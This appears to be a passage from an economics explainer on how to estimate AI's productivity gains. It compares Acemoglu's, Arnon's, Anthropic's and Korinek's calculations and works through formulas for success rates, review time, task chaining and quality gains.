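The first term is Hulten's theorem, and σ appears only in the second. Suppose s is 10% and σ is 0. If AI makes the task 1.1 times as fast, the second term reduces the first by about 4%. If AI makes it five times as fast, the reduction is 72%, and even this longer approximation is inaccurate.

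When gains are large, the way the analyst expresses them also matters. A fivefold speedup is an 80% saving in time, a gain of 1.61 in natural logarithms, and a 400% increase in output per hour. Published versions of the calculation use all three, and each implies a different value of σ. Multiplying the share by the time saving gives 1 − 1/U under Amdahl's law, where σ is 0. Multiplying it by the logarithm gives ln U at σ = 1, and multiplying it by the increase in output per hour gives U − 1 at σ = 2.

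### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known use of the theorem is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity over ten years. He started from ratings of which tasks AI could help with, which put about 20% of work, weighted by its contribution to GDP, within AI's reach. He then assumed that firms would find AI profitable for 23% of that work, and that it would cut the cost of the tasks concerned by a little over 14%:

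0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046

0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

AI therefore affects 4.6% of tasks and raises productivity by about 0.66% in total over the decade. The 14% cost saving is lower than the labour savings reported in trials because labour is only part of a task's cost, and Acemoglu assumes that AI doesn't reduce the rest.

With U at 1.0066, the short formula, 1 − 1/U, gives 0.66%, about a seventh of the 4.6% share of tasks that Acemoglu started with. The formula assumes that the affected tasks cost nothing once AI does them, while Acemoglu assumes that they keep about 86% of their cost. Dividing the 0.66% by the saving per task, as in the full inverse of Amdahl's law, gives 0.0066/0.144, or 4.6%.

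The 4.6% covers every task on which firms profitably use AI, including those where AI only helps a worker, so it also isn't a share of tasks that need no human time.

Critics of the estimate mostly object to its scope. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones from the start. The formula does leave out new products and faster scientific discovery, so 0.66% shouldn't be treated as a ceiling on growth, but these omissions don't affect the conversion between a share of tasks and a cost saving. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) points out that the evidence for the cost saving comes mostly from tasks that are relatively easy for AI, and that complex tasks will be harder to hand over. The saving could therefore be too high, but it could also be too low, because the evidence comes from AI systems much weaker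 than today's.

### Different answers from the same formula

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used Acemoglu's method and got a larger effect. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Much of the difference comes from how Acemoglu and Arnon interpret the same task ratings. Eloundou and colleagues, who produced the ratings, sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could complete to a high standard, and gave each category a score.

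| Share of the task AI could do | Original score | Acemoglu's weight | Arnon's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% to 90% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 90% to 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both economists meant to count only tasks of which AI could do more than half. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read a score of 0.5 as exactly half and so excluded the middle category, which the original definitions put at 50% to 90%. Arnon includes it and finds that 40% of labour income is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's share. Arnon's reading follows the definitions more closely, but it makes the result sensitive to the cutoff, because a task has a weight of zero if AI could do 49% of it and 70% if AI could do 51%. Giving the second category a weight of 0.25 raises the exposed share to 48% and the projected gain for 2075 to 4.4%.

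Arnon keeps the assumption that firms will automate 23% of exposed tasks, so just under 10% of GDP is affected. He assumes labour savings of 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades. He also adds a timetable for adoption based on earlier technologies such as personal computers and cloud computing.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a much higher result from nearly the same starting point. It multiplies an exposed share of 19.9% by a productivity effect of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%, which comes to about 20% over ten years. Two choices explain most of the difference from Acemoglu's 0.66%. First, the paper doesn't exclude tasks where AI would be unprofitable. Applying Acemoglu's estimate that 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate would alone cut the result to 4.6%. Second, the paper uses the increase in output per hour, while Acemoglu uses a cost saving.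 A 175.1% increase in output per hour means that work takes 64% less time. Using that time saving would give 7%, and using the logarithm of the output ratio would give 12%.

### An estimate from conversations with Claude

Acemoglu took the saving per task from a few trials. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory instead used 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai. They had Claude estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with AI, and they matched the conversations to tasks in O*NET.

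Claude also estimated how workers in each occupation divide their time between tasks, such as 23% for programmers writing and maintaining code. Tamkin and McCrory weighted the logarithm of each task's speedup by its share of time multiplied by the occupation's share of the US wage bill. They assumed no speedup for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations. Software developers account for 19% of the total gain, while restaurants and construction contribute little because few of their tasks appear in the data.

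METR reduces the calculation to a pay-weighted share of tasks, 11%, and an 80% time saving, or a speedup of 5x:

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.177

This is a gain of roughly 18%, or 19% after converting from logarithms. Spread over the ten years that Tamkin and McCrory allow for adoption, it is their published figure of 1.8% a year for labour productivity. Amdahl's law gives a much smaller gain from the same inputs:

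U = 1/(0.89 + 0.11/5) = 1.096

The table shows how the choice of σ affects this estimate and Acemoglu's.

| σ | Acemoglu: 4.6% of tasks, 14% saving | Tamkin and McCrory: 11% of tasks, 80% saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.69% | 13% |
| 1 | 0.72% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 44% |

Acemoglu's result barely changes, because a 14% saving is small enough for Hulten's theorem to work well. Tamkin and McCrory's result depends heavily on σ. Converting it back into a share also requires the right formula. Applying the inverse of Amdahl's law to the 19% gain gives an affected share of 20%, nearly twice the original 11%.

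The logarithm also makes the estimate sensitive to small amounts of overlooked time. Anthropic acknowledges that the conversations don't show how long users spend checking or finishing Claude's work. If this extra work doubled the time each task takes with AI, the saving would still be 60%, but the total gain would fall from 18% to 10%. Anthropic later roughly halved its estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails at, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

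When converted to total factor productivity, Tamkin and McCrory's gain is about 16 times Acemoglu's. Their share of tasks is only 2.4 times his, and the remaining factor of almost seven comes from the gain per task. Using the percentage saving instead of the logarithm would cut that factor by about half. Better evidence about how much time AI saves on each task would therefore do more to settle this disagreement than better ratings of which tasks AI can do.

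### Speedups within a task category

METR mainly objects that Tamkin and McCrory apply speedups from particular requests to whole O*NET tasks. For example, one O*NET task for translators covers rewriting legal documents, scientific works and news reports in another language.

Suppose a translator used to spend 18 hours a week on legal documents, which AI doesn't speed up, and two hours on short paragraphs, which it helps translate five times as fast. The same work now takes 18.4 hours instead of 20, an uplift of 1.09x. Tamkin and McCrory's method would apply the 5x speedup to all 20 hours, because only the short paragraphs appear in the conversations.

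People may also move towards the kind of work that AI speeds up most. The translator might translate many more short paragraphs and fewer long documents while still spending 20 hours a week on the category. The time data would not change, but the conversations would show more work sped up 5x. METR concludes that, with enough of this substitution, a huge speedup on observed requests could go with a tiny gain in value. Using a list of old tasks would normally make the estimate a lower bound, but METR thinks the estimate is probably too high because of this substitution.

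The objection is strong because the data can't rule it out. Tamkin and McCrory observe only the work that people bring to Claude, and they acknowledge that people probably choose the work where Claude helps most. To measure the speedup for a whole category, researchers would need a sample of all the translator's jobs, including those done without AI. If only a quarter of the hours in each category resembled the observed requests, and AI didn't speed up the rest, the total gain at σ = 1 would be 4.4% instead of 18%.

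McCrory has since co-written a paper with Korinek and others that uses much smaller gains. They start with a log gain of 0.30 to 0.45 for each piece of work done with AI, about a quarter of the 1.6 from the Claude conversations. They base this range on field trials and leading firms, and don't present it as an answer to METR. Because their model counts individual instances of a task, they don't have to apply a speedup to a whole category. For mid-2026, they assume people use AI for only a tenth of the instances of affected tasks.

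### From half of cognitive work to a third more GDP

Korinek and colleagues describe AI with five inputs, listed in the first five rows of the table. The values for 2030 are assumptions rather than forecasts. The share of all human work that AI performs is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the share of their instances done with AI. The model weights each task by its share of total pay in 2024.

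| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Instances of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on those instances | 1.35x | 1.57x | 2.2x |
| AI-performed instances that need no worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Work performed with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Work automated | 2% | 9% | 27% |
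| Total factor productivity, relative to no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, relative to no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all human work, all of it in cognitive occupations, which include managers, professionals, and sales and office workers. These occupations account for 62.4% of all work, so AI performs 48% of cognitive work, the "almost half" in the paper's summary.

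Hulten's theorem gives a first approximation of the productivity gain. Labour receives 60% of income, and the gain of 2.2x is 0.8 in logarithms:

0.6 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.144

With σ = 0.5, the exact model gives a 13.4% gain in total factor productivity. The value of 0.5 comes from earlier research on substitution between three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

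Most of the remaining GDP growth comes from extra capital. Machines and computing power do the automated work, so firms want more of both, and the return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3%. Investors respond by building 56% more capital than without AI. In logarithms, productivity adds about 0.13 to GDP and the extra capital adds about 0.21, while higher unemployment subtracts about 0.05. The total is 0.29, close to the model's exact result of 0.28, which corresponds to the 32% increase in GDP.

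Here the short formula, 1 − 1/U, gives 24% when applied to GDP and 12% when applied to total factor productivity. The GDP result is close to the 27% of work that AI has automated, but how close it is depends on how easily investors can add capital. If the capital stock couldn't grow and productivity and unemployment changed as before, GDP would rise by only about 8%, less than productivity. The formula applied to GDP would then give about 8%, although AI would be doing just as much work.

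Productivity can't show how much of AI's work is automation either. The approximate formula above doesn't include the fraction of instances that need no worker, because a given cost saving raises productivity by the same amount whether AI replaces the worker or helps them. But when AI automates an instance, the whole wage for it goes to the owners of capital instead of the worker, however small the saving. If AI took over all of the clerk's work in the law office at 99% of the clerk's wage, it would automate 50% of hours and 20% of the wage bill, but the office's costs would fall by only 0.2%. A forecaster estimating the automated share should therefore look at payroll as well as output.

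### How the weights move

All these estimates start with weights from before AI. Once AI makes some tasks cheaper, people spend their money differently, and the weights change. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, a task's new share of spending is proportional to

old share × (relative cost)^(1−σ)

When σ is below 1, a task that becomes cheaper takes a smaller share of spending, and the tasks people still do take a larger share. Tamkin and McCrory give the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still has to travel to every house. Inspections become a larger part of the job, even though the inspector does them as before.

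Suppose AI cuts the cost of the law office's clerical work by 80%. That work used to account for 20% of spending.

| σ | Clerical work's share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 56% |

If a better tool halves the cost of clerical work again, Hulten's theorem predicts a gain of 14% with the original weight of 20%, and 7% with the current weight, which is 10% at σ = 0.5. The exact gain is 6%. The original weights also understate the gain from better tools for the lawyer, because legal work has grown from 80% to 90% of spending. A forecaster who applies 2024 weights to each new generation of AI will overstate the benefit of further progress on tasks that AI already does cheaply.

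The shift also changes the automated share. In the extreme scenario, AI automates work that accounted for 16% of all spending in 2024, including payments to capital. By 2030, that work is cheaper and accounts for about 12%. Both figures correctly measure AI's share of the economy's work by value, the first at 2024 prices and the second at 2030 prices.

Changes in wages also change the weights. In the same scenario, pay is 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI, and 33.6% higher in other occupations. Because the model starts with equal wages, an hour of cognitive work in 2030 counts for about two thirds as much as an hour of other work. If AI then automated another million hours of cognitive work, current wage-bill weights would record a smaller increase than 2024 weights, only because those workers now earn less. Fixed 2024 wages avoid this when the aim is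 to track how much of the old work AI has taken over.

Arnon expects spending to shift in the opposite direction. He projects that the affected share of GDP will grow from just under 10% to around 15% over two decades, partly because more automation becomes profitable and partly because the sectors most exposed to AI, such as software, grow faster than the rest of the economy. Software's share of spending could rise even as its price falls if people buy much more of it as they get richer or as new uses appear. Both forecasts can be right if tasks within a sector are complements while customers readily switch between sectors, but then a single σ can't describe both shifts.

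## From success rates to human time saved

A success rate of 80% doesn't mean 80% automation, because people still have to instruct the AI, check its work and deal with its failures. If these tasks take long enough, people spend more time using the AI than it saves them.

### Expected time per task

Suppose a report takes an analyst h hours to write by hand. If the analyst delegates it to AI, instructing the AI and checking the result take c hours, and if the result isn't good enough, the analyst writes the report by hand after all. With a success rate of p, the expected human time is

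c + (1 − p)h

As a share of the original h hours, the analyst saves

time saving = p − c/h

Delegation therefore saves time only if p exceeds c/h. If a report takes a person two hours to write, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes half an hour, the break-even success rate is 25%.

| Success rate (p) | Expected human hours | Time saving | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 75% | 4x |
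| 80% | 0.9 | 55% | 2.2x |
| 50% | 1.5 | 25% | 1.33x |
| 20% | 2.1 | −5% | 0.95x |

Under the strict definition, the automated share is zero in every row. Instructing and checking limit the saving to 75% even if the AI never fails. At an 80% success rate, halving the time spent instructing and checking would save more than raising the success rate to 90%.

The saving for a whole job is the fraction of time saved on the affected tasks multiplied by those tasks' share of hours. If Claude succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that fill half of a worker's hours, and instructing it and checking its work take a quarter of the time those tasks normally take, the worker saves 27.5% of their hours, not the 40% that Anthropic counts as work Claude can do.

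A success rate for a mix of tasks needs to be weighted by hours, because AI tends to fail more often on long tasks. In a sample of requests that customers' software sent to Claude in November 2025, Anthropic found success rates of around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for those of five hours or more. Suppose a job consists of eight one-hour tasks, at which AI succeeds 90% of the time, and two eight-hour tasks, at which it succeeds 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 80%, but the successful attempts cover only 57% of the hours. If instructing the AI and checking its work take a quarter of each task's normal time, the saving is 32% of the hours.

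### The GDPval calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) made this calculation for 220 of OpenAI's professional tasks. Experts reported how long the tasks took them, 404 minutes on average, and other professionals checked those times. Graders then spent an average of 109 minutes comparing AI results with the experts' own work. The calculation sets c to these 109 minutes plus the few minutes the AI ran, and counts an attempt as a success if the grader preferred the AI's result.

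With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the expected time in minutes is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360

That is an uplift of 1.12x, or a time saving of 11%.

| Model | Win rate | Uplift counting only the AI's running time | Uplift with one attempt | Uplift with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
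| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The break-even win rate is about 28%, so experts would lose time by delegating to GPT-4o and gain almost nothing from o4-mini. These are all older models, but if review still took 109 minutes, even a model that won every comparison would give an uplift of only 3.6x.

The 1.12x is probably too low if the work only needs to be usable, because a result can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough. Other graders reviewed the results that had lost and rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, 23% as better than the expert's after all, and most of the rest as acceptable. If only the bad and catastrophic results needed redoing, the success rate would be about 82% and the uplift 2.2x. Part of that time saving would come from accepting work worse than the expert's.

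The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to write instructions. GDPval's requests include all the context the AI needs, and GPT-5 did worse in a test with requests less than half as long. With one attempt, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, so a professional who spent 45 minutes writing a complete request would lose the whole gain. But companies often review people's work too, and if the expert's work also needed a 109-minute review, the uplift would rise from 1.12x to 1.20x.

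The formula counts human time but not the price of the AI. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per task, so its price hardly mattered here. But according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. A company that pays such prices may decide not to delegate a task even if delegating it would save time.

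### Retrying and repairing

If an attempt fails, the analyst can ask the AI to try again. When each attempt has the same chance of success, the expected time with up to n attempts is

c(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p + (1 − p)ⁿh

The first term is the time spent on the attempts and the second is the time spent writing the report by hand if all of them fail. With no limit on attempts, the expected time is c/p. The table gives the savings for the two-hour report.

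| Success rate | One attempt | Up to two attempts | Until one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 66% | 69% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 20% | −5% | −9% | −25% |

Retrying pays under the same condition as the first attempt, that p exceeds c/h. Below that rate, each further attempt adds to the loss.

But an AI that fails once is often more likely to fail again. If it can't read the spreadsheet the report depends on, a second attempt will probably fail for the same reason. In an extreme case, a 50% success rate could mean the AI always succeeds on half the reports and never on the others. Allowing a second attempt would then lower the saving from 25% to 12.5%.

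GDPval's 1.39x speedup for repeated attempts applies GPT-5's average win rate of 39% to every task. If GPT-5 instead won 70% of the time on half the tasks and 8% on the rest, retrying until it succeeded would take about 790 minutes per task on average, almost twice as long as doing the work by hand. Professionals would lose less time by giving up after a failure or two. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the speedup because people improve their instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing. The true figure could therefore be above or below 1.39x.

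Often the analyst can repair a failed result instead of starting again. If a repair takes r hours, the expected time is

c + (1 − p)r

If repairs take half an hour, the AI saves 70% of the time on the two-hour report at an 80% success rate, and 55% at a 20% success rate. So an AI that usually fails can save more than half the time if its mistakes are quick to fix. But repairs can take longer than doing the work by hand, for example when an engineer spends an hour debugging the AI's code before giving up and rewriting it. If r is three hours for the report, the AI saves no time at a 50% success rate.

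People also correct AI agents while the agents work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often coding agents succeeded at its researchers' tasks. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Success rates measured this way already reflect human help, so c has to include the time people spent helping.

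The number of interventions doesn't measure how much time they took. Suppose people intervene in six of ten successful six-hour tasks. The help takes 2% of the original 60 hours if each of the six tasks needs ten minutes of it, and 20% if each needs two hours. OpenAI also excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, so its success rates may not apply to open-ended research, where success is harder to judge.

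### Failures that review misses

Reviewers don't catch every failure. If review catches a share d of them and each missed failure eventually costs L hours, the expected time is

c + (1 − p)(dh + (1 − d)L)

Suppose the AI succeeds at 80% of the two-hour reports and the analyst catches nine in ten failures. If each missed failure takes ten hours to fix, the saving falls from 55% to 47%. If it takes 100 hours, delegating the reports takes 43% longer than writing them by hand.

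In GDPval, graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results, or roughly 2% of all its attempts, as catastrophic, meaning that using them could do serious harm, as with a wrong diagnosis. If review missed a tenth of these results and each led to a loss of 100 hours, they would add about 11 minutes to the average task, a quarter of the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves. GDPval acknowledges that its calculation omits such losses.

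Trials that stop the clock when a worker hands in the result can overstate the time saved if the worker reviews it carelessly. If the analyst spends six minutes on instructions and submits whatever the AI produces, the trial records a time saving of 95%. But if a fifth of the reports are unusable and each later adds ten hours of work, delegation takes 5% more time on average than working by hand.

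Reviewers can also reject good work. GDPval's human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, though they were choosing the better of two results rather than deciding whether one was usable. If the analyst wrongly rejects a tenth of the good reports and rewrites them, the expected time rises by 0.1ph, or about ten minutes per report at an 80% success rate.

If the AI is reliable enough, the analyst can save more time by not checking at all. Suppose instructions take 0.1 hours, review takes 0.4 hours and catches nine in ten failures, and a missed failure costs ten hours. Catching a failure saves the difference between ten hours and the two it takes to write the report by hand. Review is then worth its time only if the AI fails more often than

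0.4/(0.9 × 8) = 5.6%

At a success rate of about 94%, people save 67% of their time with or without review. At 99%, they save 74% with review and 90% without. Raising the success rate by five percentage points can therefore increase the time saved by 23 points, because people stop reviewing the work. If each missed failure wastes 100 hours, review remains worthwhile until the success rate reaches about 99.5%. Two tasks with the same success rate can have very different automated shares if errors in one waste much more time.

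### Choosing what to delegate

The saving also depends on whether people can predict which tasks the AI will do well. Suppose instructing and checking take a quarter of a task's normal time and the AI succeeds half the time. If nobody can predict where it will succeed, delegating everything saves 25%. If the AI always succeeds on a known half of the tasks, people can delegate only that half and save 37.5%. With perfect foresight, the formula becomes

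time saving = p(1 − c/h)

The difference between the two formulas is (1 − p)c/h, the time wasted on failed attempts. If people know in advance which tasks the model will complete successfully, delegating those tasks can save time even when the overall success rate is below break-even. At a 20% success rate, delegating only the fifth of tasks that will succeed saves 15% of the time, while delegating all of them loses 5%. Experts who knew which GDPval tasks GPT-4o would win could save 9% of their time, whereas trying it on every task would lose them 15%.

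Success rates from usage data are hard to apply to other tasks because real users can partly predict what will work. Anthropic had Claude judge its own success and found a rate of 67% in conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, and 49% for single requests sent by customers' software. For those requests, success fell to 50% at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. Anthropic had to extrapolate the chat data to 19 hours to reach the same rate. METR, which used a fixed set of software tasks, estimated a 50% success rate at about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

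Chat users can correct Claude as they go, which probably explains part of the difference. They also choose which tasks to bring, and Anthropic warns that if they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, the observed rate will overstate what Claude can do across all tasks. A forecaster who applied the 67% to work that people don't currently give Claude would probably overestimate the time saved. The measured rate might not rise when a better model is released, because users may bring harder tasks.

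Anthropic (2026) later reported that more experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, even though they attempted higher-value tasks. This may be because they give clearer instructions or are better at choosing what to delegate. Either would increase the time saved even if the AI did not improve.

### Anthropic's adjusted growth estimate

Anthropic originally estimated from Claude conversations that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. This estimate did not account for failures. In January 2026, Anthropic multiplied the gain on each task by Claude's success rate on it, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using chat data and 1.0 using requests from customers' software.

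This adjustment is smaller than the one the expected-time formula implies. In the average chat, Claude estimated that a task would take 3.1 hours without AI and 15.4 minutes with it, which is a 12x speedup. Anthropic's method multiplies the logarithm of the speedup by the success rate. For this average chat, that gives

12^0.67 = 5.3x

If users instead had to redo the failed third by hand, they would save 67% − 8% = 59% of the time, an uplift of only 2.4x. The logarithm of the uplift would fall by about two thirds instead of one third. Cutting the 1.8 points by the same proportion would give about 0.6, but this is only a rough check because it uses averages across all conversations.

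Anthropic justifies its method by assuming that each task has several parts and that people use AI only on the parts where it works. Knowing which parts those are would avoid failed attempts, but these take little time when an attempt lasts 15 minutes and the task takes three hours. If AI did two thirds of a task at 12x speed and the user did the rest by hand, the uplift would be 2.6x. Most of the difference between 2.6x and 5.3x comes from the logarithm, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the parts. That elasticity is too high for a task such as a tax return, where extra work on one section can't make up for leaving another unfinished.

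The 0.6-point estimate could still be too low, because users can often repair a failed answer or reuse some of it. It could also be too high, because the 15 minutes may not include time people spend checking the answer after the conversation.

Failures matter less if the tasks in a job are strong complements. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, Anthropic's estimate falls from 0.7–0.9 points to 0.6–0.8 points after adjusting for failures. The tasks that AI doesn't speed up already limit output, so making AI more reliable on the others adds little.

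### Checking only the end of a chain

The calculations so far treat each task separately, but people can have AI do several steps in a row and check only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by the economist Mert Demirer and co-authors, gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the middle three steps, the data scientist can check only the draft. In that case, AI has automated the search and the analysis, and augmented the drafting.

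The AI has to get every step right, so if failures are independent, the chain's success rate is the product of the success rates of its steps. In the model, the worker repeats the chain until it succeeds, with an expected time of

c/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

where c is the time to instruct the AI and check the final result once, and each q is the success rate of one step. A longer chain needs fewer checks but fails more often.

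Suppose a job has four steps that each take an hour by hand. Instructing the AI and checking its result takes 0.6 hours, whether the AI does one step or all four. The table shows which arrangement takes the least human time at each success rate.

| Success rate per step | Best arrangement | Steps that nobody does or checks | Expected human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | Everything by hand | 0 of 4 | 4.0 |
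| 56% | Two chains of two steps | 2 of 4 | 3.8 |
| 70% | Two chains of two steps | 2 of 4 | 2.4 |
| 72% | One chain of four steps | 3 of 4 | 2.2 |
| 90% | One chain of four steps | 3 of 4 | 0.9 |

As the success rate rises from 54% to 56%, the share of steps automated jumps from zero to half, but human time falls by only 4%. A forecaster counting automated steps would see a sudden change that would barely show up in a time-use study. The larger saving comes later, as better AI makes the chains succeed more often. The June 2026 version of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* compares this pattern to the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology shows little benefit until firms have reorganised around it.

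Chains can also include steps that people do faster than AI. Suppose the middle step of three takes 15 minutes by hand, while having AI do it and checking the result takes over half an hour. Doing that step by hand would split the AI's work in two, and each part would need its own check. If AI is reliable enough at all three steps, having it do the middle one too saves time overall. A list of tasks that AI does faster than people would omit steps like this one, even though they would be automated.

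The order of the steps matters for the same reason, even when the average success rate stays the same. In an example by Demirer and co-authors, every step takes five units of time by hand and one unit to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at easy steps but only 10% of the time at hard ones. A job with five easy and five hard steps takes 50 units by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best use of AI cuts this to 30. If the easy steps come one after another, AI can do them all with a single check, and the job takes 26.

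Demirer and co-authors looked for such chains in 872 US occupations. They had a language model order each occupation's O\*NET tasks and used Anthropic's data to identify which tasks people do with Claude. These tasks are next to each other more often than they would be in random orderings, and their runs average 1.45 tasks. Occupations whose AI-suitable tasks are more scattered also use AI for a smaller share of their tasks.

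This is better evidence that AI use clusters than that people save time by skipping checks. AI use may cluster because neighbouring tasks are similar and AI is good at both. The paper partly addresses this by comparing similar tasks in different occupations, and finds that people are more likely to use AI for a task if they also use it for the tasks next to it. But the data don't show whether anyone checked the work between tasks, and the average run length of 1.45 tasks means that most runs contain only one. The paper doesn't claim that the relationships are causal.

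The model's weakest assumption is that checking a chain takes the same time regardless of its length. A data scientist who reads only the final report may not notice that the AI used the wrong year's data, and tracing the error back could take longer than checking each step would have. In the four-step example, if checking a chain of four took twice as long as checking a chain of two, the longer chain would never save time, however reliable the AI became.

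## Quality gains beside time savings

A success rate records only whether AI's work is good enough to use. AI can also improve the quality of work, which is harder to convert into a share of work automated. If an analyst uses AI to write a better report in the same eight hours, AI has removed no labour, although the employer gets more for the analyst's wages. A time saving is already in hours, but to combine it with a quality gain, one must first assign a value to the quality.

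### Ways to price quality

One way to measure a quality gain is to estimate how long a person would need to reach the same quality without AI. If the analyst would need 12 hours to write the better report unaided, the uplift is 12/8, or 1.5x. Another is to compare what buyers would pay for each version. If clients pay $1,000 for the ordinary report and $1,100 for the better one, the uplift is 1.1x.

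We can also count how often the work passes a fixed standard. If a lenient client accepts 80% of ordinary reports and 96% of the better ones, the analyst produces 1.2 times as many acceptable reports per hour. If a strict client accepts 20% of ordinary reports and 60% of the better ones, the analyst produces 3 times as many.

| What we compare | With AI | Without AI | Uplift (U) | 1 − 1/U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
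| Working time alone | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1x | 0% |
| Time to reach the better quality | 8 hours | 12 hours | 1.5x | 33% |
| Price of the report | $1,100 | $1,000 | 1.1x | 9% |
| Share that a lenient client accepts | 96% | 80% | 1.2x | 17% |
| Share that a strict client accepts | 60% | 20% | 3x | 67% |

The analyst spends eight hours on each report in every row, so the last column usually doesn't measure labour that AI removed. The exception is when the analyst has to rewrite every rejected report from scratch until the strict client accepts it. Each accepted report then takes 40 hours on average without AI and 13.3 with it, so the 67% is a real saving in hours. If the client just throws the rejected reports away, the analyst works as long as before.

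The first two prices differ because unaided time measures what the extra quality would have cost to produce without AI, while the buyer's price measures what it is worth. The analyst could have spent four more hours on each report without AI, but didn't because those hours would have added only $100 in quality and could earn $500 on ordinary reports. Pricing quality by unaided time therefore tends to overstate its value, much as new-task uplift does when AI changes the mix of tasks. Epoch AI, which estimates the unaided hours behind OpenAI's pull requests, warns that longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable. The method also fails when extra time wouldn't help much. For example, an analyst who can't read Japanese might need years to match an AI-assisted summary of Japanese sources.

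Pass rates have a different weakness because they don't measure improvements that leave work on the same side of the passing threshold, such as when a report goes from barely acceptable to excellent.

### Why the two effects don't simply multiply

The best-known experiment to find both quality gains and time savings is from early 2023. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, including marketers, consultants and managers, two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. Half could use ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, for the second task. Experienced people from the same occupations graded each text from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

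ChatGPT cut the average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. On the second task, the control group took 27 minutes and got an average grade of 3.80, while the ChatGPT group took 17 minutes and got 4.53. About a fifth of the ChatGPT group chose not to use it, and some of the control group used it anyway, so the effects of actual use were probably larger.

Multiplying the time uplift by the ratio of grades doesn't give a meaningful total, because grades don't measure amounts and their ratio depends on where the scale starts. A 40% time saving is an uplift of 1.67x, and multiplying it by the grade ratio of 1.18 gives 1.97x. If the graders had used a scale from 0 to 6, the same texts would have averaged 2.80 and 3.53, a rise of 26%, and the product would have been 2.1x.

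Multiplying is correct only if the value of a text is proportional to its grade. This was true of some participants' bonuses, because Noy and Zhang paid them $1 per grade point. At the average times and grades, the bonus per minute rises from 14 cents to 27, a factor of 1.89. If we also count half of the $10 base payment towards each task, pay per minute rises by a factor of only 1.72, because the base payment doesn't depend on quality.

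The averages also don't show how the gains differed between participants. Those with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on the second and finished about ten minutes sooner. Those with high grades on the first task saved about as much time, but their grades did not improve, so there is no quality gain to multiply their time savings by.

Noy and Zhang also required a fifth of the participants to spend exactly 15 minutes on each task. AI could help these participants only by improving the text, and their grades rose by 0.33 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant in such a small group. The formula 1 − 1/U gives 0% for them and 40% for the others, although everyone used the same tool on the same kinds of task. The measured time saving therefore depends on whether people can stop work early.

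For participants who could stop early, the 40% time saving is probably close to what they would have saved by only matching their old quality. Most submitted ChatGPT's text with little or no editing, and their grades were no higher than those of raw ChatGPT output, so they spent little extra time on improving quality. However, the tasks didn't require precise facts, and Noy and Zhang expect fact-checking to reduce the saving in real work.

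### Time, quality and pay across 13 models

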